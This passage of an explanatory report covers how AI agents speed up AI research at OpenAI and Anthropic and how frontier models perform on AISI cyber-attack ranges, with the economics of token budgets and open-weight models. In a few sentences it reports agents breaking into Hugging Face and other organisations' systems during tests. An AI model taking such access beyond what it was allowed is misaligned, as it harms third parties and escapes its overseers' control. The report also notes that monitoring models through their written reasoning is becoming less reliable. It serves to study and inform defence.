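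OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found that every category had grown since January. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, so agents have taken over much more of "build" and "run" than of "decide".

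### Monitoring runs and writing serving code

By October, the median researcher's use of AI had grown again, to $2,400 a day at list prices from about $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

OpenAI estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

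One plausible reason is that monitoring a run and writing serving code require different kinds of system understanding. An agent that monitors a run compares measurements with what it expects and reports or corrects problems. It gets a steady supply of evidence, and many faults show up as a sudden change in a number. Serving code has to share memory among many users' requests, keep the chips busy and return correct answers, all at once. A change that speeds up one request can slow the others by using their memory, and the problem may appear only under heavy traffic. To write such code, an agent has to predict how the parts will interact before it sees them run.

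This fits the earlier results on fault-finding and building, but other explanations are possible. Most training runs may have no serious fault while an agent watches them, so the agent could often succeed by correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. Serving code may also have to meet a stricter standard, since a program that is correct but 10% slower than the old one would probably count as a failure.

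The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear, the percentage covers delegated tasks, not all research tasks of that length. An extreme example shows how much the mix can matter. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If they start by delegating only serving tasks and later make 39% of the tasks monitoring, the average rises from 25% to

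0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% = 46%

although the agents haven't improved at all. The real change was certainly less extreme than this, but the September report did find that monitoring was one of the uses that grew.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate. Running old and new models on the same tasks, or comparing success within narrow types of work, separates this effect from improvement in the models.

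### From a success rate to a faster project

A success rate can't be read as a speedup, because people have to check the agent's work and redo what it gets wrong. If a failed attempt is worthless, then

human time per task = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task by hand

Suppose a task takes a person three hours by hand, delegating it to an AI system and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes failed tasks by hand. At a success rate of 23%, delegating reduces the average human time from 180 minutes to about 159. At 46% it falls to 117 minutes, and at 79% to 58. The person therefore gets through monitoring tasks about three times as fast, but serving tasks, at a 25% success rate, only about 1.2 times as fast. If checking a piece of serving code took an hour, delegating the task would take more human time on average than doing it by hand.

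Speeding up some tasks has a limited effect on a whole project. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same,

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Take a project of ten days in which six days' work becomes ten times faster. Those six days shrink to 0.6 and the other four remain, so the project takes 4.6 days and is about 2.2 times faster. The unchanged work used to take 40% of the time and now takes 87%, so making the agents still faster would barely help. These are the speedups for other values:

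| Share of work that agents speed up | That work becomes 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once agents are fast, extending them to more kinds of work speeds up research more than making them faster. If agents do 60% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research overall goes about 2.2 times as fast. Extending them to 95% of the work raises that to about 6.9 times, while making the original 60% instant raises it only to 2.5 times.

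The same limit makes the amount of code a company writes a poor measure of its progress. An example in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR involves researchers who spend half their time coding and whose ideas each need a fixed amount of coding and other work. Even instant coding would only double the number of ideas they could finish, and therefore the amount of code they write. If a company's code output rises by more than that, its researchers must be writing more code for each idea or testing many more weak ideas.

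The formula treats the tasks as fixed, so in some cases it underestimates the speedup. Researchers can change their methods to do more of whatever has become faster. If analysis takes minutes instead of days, they can study old experiments more closely and run fewer new ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Finding out whether all this makes models improve faster requires measuring the models rather than the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by an outside group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the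 use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

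The estimate depends on which models and methods METR includes:

- With other reasonable ways of analysing the data, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.
- Unreleased models raise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 with the addition of recent internal models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

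Some news reports omitted METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as fast as a year ago. The restriction matters because, in METR's time-horizon update, models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR is also uncertain about the link between its benchmark measure and wider abilities.

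### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the index now grows 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described early signs of this. So the 80% refers mainly to AI that helps people work rather than replacing them.

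A speedup of this size can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability. The acceleration coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained with more reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of programming problems on which models had only five attempts and no outside tools.

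The arrival of reasoning models can't fully explain METR's result, because METR's baseline runs to October 2025 and already includes about a year of them. But their arrival shows that a better training method can double the rate of progress even when AI does little of the research. A doubling is therefore weak evidence that AI is automating research unless researchers can rule out a similar improvement in method.

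METR may have ruled this out, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that it includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the full version. METR also warns that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

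The evidence for faster progress on benchmarks is therefore fairly good, and readers can examine much of it, but accepting the 80% figure depends almost entirely on trusting METR's judgement. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

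The exact figure matters because Anthropic has a threshold close to it. The company's safety policy calls for a response when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly explains the increase. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, but the uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the company had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it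 plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

More regular measurements would help show how AI affects the speed of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee agents, and how they allocate computing power. However, midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and improving its models.

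### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has nearly doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one input to progress. Cotra works this out in three steps.

A model's ability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Training compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so better algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose half of past progress came from each source. For total progress to double,

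0.5 + 0.5 × m = 2

so m is 3, and algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two thirds of past progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the total speedup and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. In a simple economic model in which their work and their experiments matter equally,

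progress in algorithms = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research work.

New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need about a tenfold speedup to sustain the current rate of progress. This is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is far more useful than a team of ten people who have to coordinate.

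Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

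The square-root model is also much more optimistic than the bottleneck formula. In the square-root model, a hundredfold increase in research work makes progress ten times faster, with no upper limit as work increases further. In the bottleneck formula, if 40% of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can't become more than 2.5 times faster, however much the rest improves. The two make different assumptions about whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. It can to some extent, since a good researcher may learn from one experiment what a poor one learns from five. But thinking alone won't show how a new training method behaves at large scale if nobody has tried it.

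### The case for superhuman researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects this acceleration to continue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

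Their best argument is that progress doesn't need to accelerate any further for this to happen in 2027. They estimated how quickly AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, has been improving, and extended the trend in a straight line. They also used several other methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
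| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of benchmark gains on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model in which software progress sustains itself | During 2027 |
| The project's full model, limited to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

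Most of these methods leave out the further speedup that AI would cause as it improved, so their dates could be too late. The full model includes this speedup and gives the earliest date. That date moves later when Lifland and colleagues also require AI to have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic. METR's report influenced the forecasters most, and they derived the 1.7 in their full model from it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7 speedup by November below 4%. The model may well have been too cautious, but the estimate of 1.7 could also be too high, and readers can't check the evidence that would settle this. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

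Others expect something similar a little later. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated in May that there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and points out that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

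### The case for a slower effect

People who expect slower progress can point to the work agents still do least. Planning made up very little of their output at OpenAI, and METR's staff reportedly found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. If judgement stays at human speed, it will take up a growing share of researchers' time as everything else gets faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

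Judgement may also be slow to improve, because developers can't easily train models on work that software can't check. The AI Futures Project's shortest forecasts depend on research taste continuing to improve at its recent rate. The public evidence for that trend is thinner than the evidence for better coding.

Waiting for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a research cycle takes 30 days, including 20 spent waiting for training runs. Doing the other ten days' work ten times faster shortens the cycle to 21 days, which makes research only about 1.4 times faster. Even if that work were instant, research would be only 1.5 times faster. Agents can reduce some of the waiting by choosing better experiments, testing ideas on smaller models, or writing code that makes each run faster. The gains from using smaller models would depend on how well small experiments predict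 large ones.

Computing power is a related limit, which OpenAI expects may become more important. Researchers can partly adapt when they lose some of it, as they did at OpenAI in August. After early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, OpenAI required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2%. However, experiments on weaker models may have contributed less to progress.

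These limits don't rule out a large effect, because they already existed in the year when METR measured the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further in the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so sceptics can't see whether METR considered their strongest arguments. A limit can also be hard to detect before it takes effect. In the ten-day project, the work that agents didn't speed up took less than half of the time until they sped up the rest.

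Companies may also choose to slow down. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects general progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring, Kahn reports. Researchers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable. If companies insist on understanding what their agents are doing before letting them do more, the speed of research will depend partly on how quickly monitoring improves.

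## Cyberattack and cyber defence

An agent that can repair a network has many of the abilities needed to break into one. An intruder has to work out how an unfamiliar system fits together, use many tools to examine it, and combine small weaknesses into a path to something valuable.

### Why an intruder has to understand the system

Suppose an online shop has three weaknesses. An old test server still accepts connections from the internet. The test server holds a password for the backup system. The backup system holds a copy of the customer database. An engineer looking at each weakness separately might rate all three as minor, since the test server has no customer data and outsiders can't reach the backup system directly. But an outsider who got into the test server could use the password there to reach the backup system and copy the customer records.

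The intruder can't plan this whole path from outside, because they find the password only once they are on the test server. Each new machine reveals more connections, so they have to change the plan as they go. An agent that can only follow a fixed list of steps will get stuck the first time something unexpected happens.

Real attacks are usually longer than this one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, says they chain together dozens of steps across several machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

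As in other long tasks, errors compound over the steps of an attack. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never repairs an error, completes a 32-step attack in about 19% of attempts. That rate would be too low for most office work, but an attacker may need only one success, and at least one of ten such attempts succeeds 88% of the time. If nobody notices the failures, the relevant measure for attack is therefore pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) rather than pass^k (success in all k).

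### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI measures these abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attack or defence. Its first two are "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". The Last Ones is a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. AISI's experts planted the weaknesses, so a route to the goal always exists.

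AISI estimated in its March 2026 study that The Last Ones would take a human expert 14 hours, and in its April and July posts that it would take about 20 hours.

The March study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best run in the study reached step 22.

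By AISI's estimate of expert time, that run still had more than half of the work left. An expert would need about 6 hours for the 22 completed steps, or 16 minutes each, and about 8 hours for the remaining ten, or 48 minutes each. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

Models finished both ranges within two months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that it completed 22 steps on average, as many as the best single run in March, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

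With ten attempts each, the difference between three completions and six could easily be due to chance. The completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had completed that range before. AISI also concluded that its assessment of the leading models can change without a new release.

### What a larger token budget buys

In the March study, progress rose steadily with the number of tokens an agent could spend. The relationship was log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

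average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, a gain of about 6 steps from a tenfold increase in tokens. The same increase raised progress by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

Increasing the token budget takes money but no technical skill. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At a constant price per token, the first ten steps cost about $8.50 and the next six about $76. These sums are small for a criminal group or a government.

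The formula can't hold indefinitely. It predicts about 22 steps for Opus 4.6 with a billion tokens, but a model that lacks the skill for step 18 may never get past it, however many tokens it uses. Progress curves don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a skill or because it lost track of a long task.

Budgets also affect estimates of the rate of progress. AISI has a separate set of narrower tasks that each test a skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. It uses these to calculate a cyber time horizon, like METR's but at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, at which rate the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year.

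Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The exact margin is unknown because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there has been a sudden jump, arguing that the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It points to a forecast from early 2025 that correctly predicted scores on a software engineering benchmark a year later. The forecast's accuracy is a fair reason to expect steady growth in coding ability, but it doesn't explain why two models exceeded AISI's trend for cyberattack. In May, AISI was unsure whether those two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

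### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. AISI followed standard defensive practice and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find a route that AISI didn't know about.

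The results appeared on 1 December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models received a goal and nothing else. The times and costs below, from the technical report, are as given by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
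| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

(An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

Twelve successes in a row show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success wasn't luck, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released only in July, and AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

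The way the two Astra models worked also surprised AISI. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra used the same cycle of experiment and prediction in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the systems were much smaller.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compare this with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how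 fast human attackers would have been.

### What the ranges leave out

None of the three ranges has people defending it. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower don't have defensive software either, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate alerts and shut an intruder out.

This omission matters more for long attacks than for short ones. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that a security team acts on in time. The chance of completing 32 steps without such an alarm is 0.95^32, or 19%, so the team would stop about four attacks in five. If the chance were 1% per step, the team would stop about one in four. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted the equivalent of nearly two working days, which would give an alert team time to respond. The scores could therefore greatly overstate the risk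 to a defended network, but only if its alarms work and somebody is watching them.

Zero Energy also differs from a real company's network in other ways:

- It is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. A real network would offer more ways in, but also more to search through.
- One of Windows's built-in security features was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
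- Its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow, so the test doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do damage.

AISI also set up the network incorrectly, giving the models more access at the start than it had intended, so they effectively began with a foothold inside. The earlier ranges begin at a similar point, so all three mainly test how well a model moves through a network and provide much less evidence of how well it gets in. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in the next version.

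Other conditions tended to lower the scores. The models worked alone, with no internet access, and AISI believes that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human expert could improve the results, which it describes as a floor. But AISI had also disabled OpenAI's safeguards, so the scores show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCyber, a benchmark that tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings are a poor guide to what models find difficult. Still, the results support AISI's finding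 that models improved greatly within a few months but still have limits on real targets.

### A search of AISI's own cloud

A defender can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before an attacker does. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI tried this on the cloud platform where its own researchers work. For two weeks, AISI's engineers used several leading models to look for misconfigurations, which are settings that give somebody more access than they should have. They searched a separate copy of the platform that had the same defences as the real one but no real data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

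They tried three methods. In the first, which was the easiest to start, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported problems. In the second, an agent worked by itself inside the copy and tried to access information it shouldn't be able to read. In the third, a security researcher directed a model, approved each action before it ran, and followed up the best leads by hand.

Reading the code produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", and also the most false alarms. Many of the problems were less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already prevented by another part of the code, which the model hadn't checked. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so this method took the most human time, although it was the quickest to set up.

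AISI doesn't say how many reports were false or how many hours its engineers spent on them, but the effect is easy to calculate:

human time per real flaw = time to review one report ÷ share of reports that are real

If a review takes 45 minutes and one report in ten is real, an experienced engineer spends seven and a half hours reviewing reports for each real flaw. The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, so the engineers' time could easily have been the larger expense.

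The other two methods took more work to set up but gave clearer results. Both found a serious misconfiguration that nobody had known about. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data, without the victims clicking on anything. One model found this path for under £150. The engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the misconfiguration.

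Unlike a reader of code, an agent that acts on the system can confirm that a flaw is real by using it to reach the data, which also settles how serious the flaw is. Similarly, agents building systems did best when they could check their own work.

AISI's basic commercial alert system didn't flag any of the agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. An organisation with only the basic system would have been nearly as exposed as the undefended ranges.

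The study covers one platform belonging to an organisation with unusual expertise in AI and security, so a typical company might find it harder to sort the reports. But all the models found problems worth fixing, which suggests that defenders don't need to wait for access to the best one.

### OpenAI's classification of Astra

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for dangerous cyber abilities, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

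- it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems, and write working attacks for them, without human help;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, met the threshold. It had classed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High at most. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all the model's work as an agent. (Astra had played no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face.)

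Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

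AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating, particularly its second condition. It is debatable whether a network without a security team counts as a well-protected target. The evidence for the first condition comes from real software, so it doesn't depend on that question.

OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software also checks conversations for misuse, so a request that the model accepts may still be blocked. OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate security work at first. It gave access to the most advanced abilities first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

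### How long before anyone can download these abilities

Safeguards of this kind only work if the company runs the model itself. Once an open-weight model is public, people can copy it, undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and run it without monitoring, and the developer can't withdraw it. Defenders therefore have as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

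In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate of six to seven months.

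A short lag can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model six to seven months behind can complete tasks only 36% to 41% as long.

If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026, would arrive between January and April 2027. This is a rough guide at best, because AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview, and Zero Energy came later still.

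Price may matter as much as the date. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but for the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run it about 70 times, each time against a different company.

### Attacks since September 2026

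Criminals have begun to work in this way. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use harnesses that security professionals developed to test their clients' defences. They combine these with cheap open-weight models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

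The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. But the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, adjust immediately after a failure, and cost little to run at scale. They can now find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks interrupted services and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

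These attacks are much less sophisticated than what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. They succeed because many organisations haven't taken basic precautions, which the NCSC believes would have prevented nearly all of them. They also leave many signs that a defender can detect, though future harnesses may be built to leave fewer.

The NCSC's account doesn't include numbers, so the size of the rise is hard to judge. Reports could also have increased partly because investigators have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering many more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if most attackers are still using old flaws and haven't needed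 new ones.

The NCSC's tone became more urgent after the Zero Energy results. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urged organisations to reassess their risks. The NCSC had already warned in November, in *Cyber chief* (2026), that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Cooling Tower is the only one of AISI's three ranges that simulates critical infrastructure, and a model had finished it by May.

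### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

A model can be good enough for attack well before it is good enough for unsupervised defence, because attack requires less reliability. An attacking agent can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, but a defending agent that can block connections without human approval has to be right almost every time. If it makes 500 decisions a day and 99% are correct, it makes five mistakes a day, and one of them might shut down a payment service.

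Defenders are also slower to act on what they learn. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an agent finds it, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine. Major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in October. Suppose a company receives 300 relevant fixes a month and has the staff to install 200. Its backlog grows by 100 a month, and attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Finding flaws faster makes such a company less safe until it can also install fixes faster.

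Defenders have advantages too. They can read their own source code, test without having to hide, and get approved access to the best models months before comparable open-weight ones appear. They also don't have to find every weakness. The path through AISI's cloud needed five steps, so preventing any one would have blocked it. If a round of improvements has a 20% chance of removing each step independently, the whole path has a 33% chance of surviving (0.8^5).

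Over a longer period, a fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker can use a flaw only until somebody repairs it. If agents find flaws faster than programmers create them, fewer will remain and attackers will have to spend more for each one. This could take years, since companies keep old equipment for a long time and some of it will never receive another update. It may also not happen at all. Carlini worries about programmers releasing AI-written software that nobody has examined, which could add new flaws as fast as agents find the old ones.

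## Accidents on live systems and misuse of laboratory tools

An agent with access to live systems can do unintended harm. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Social scientists have debated since the 1980s whether careful management can prevent such accidents.

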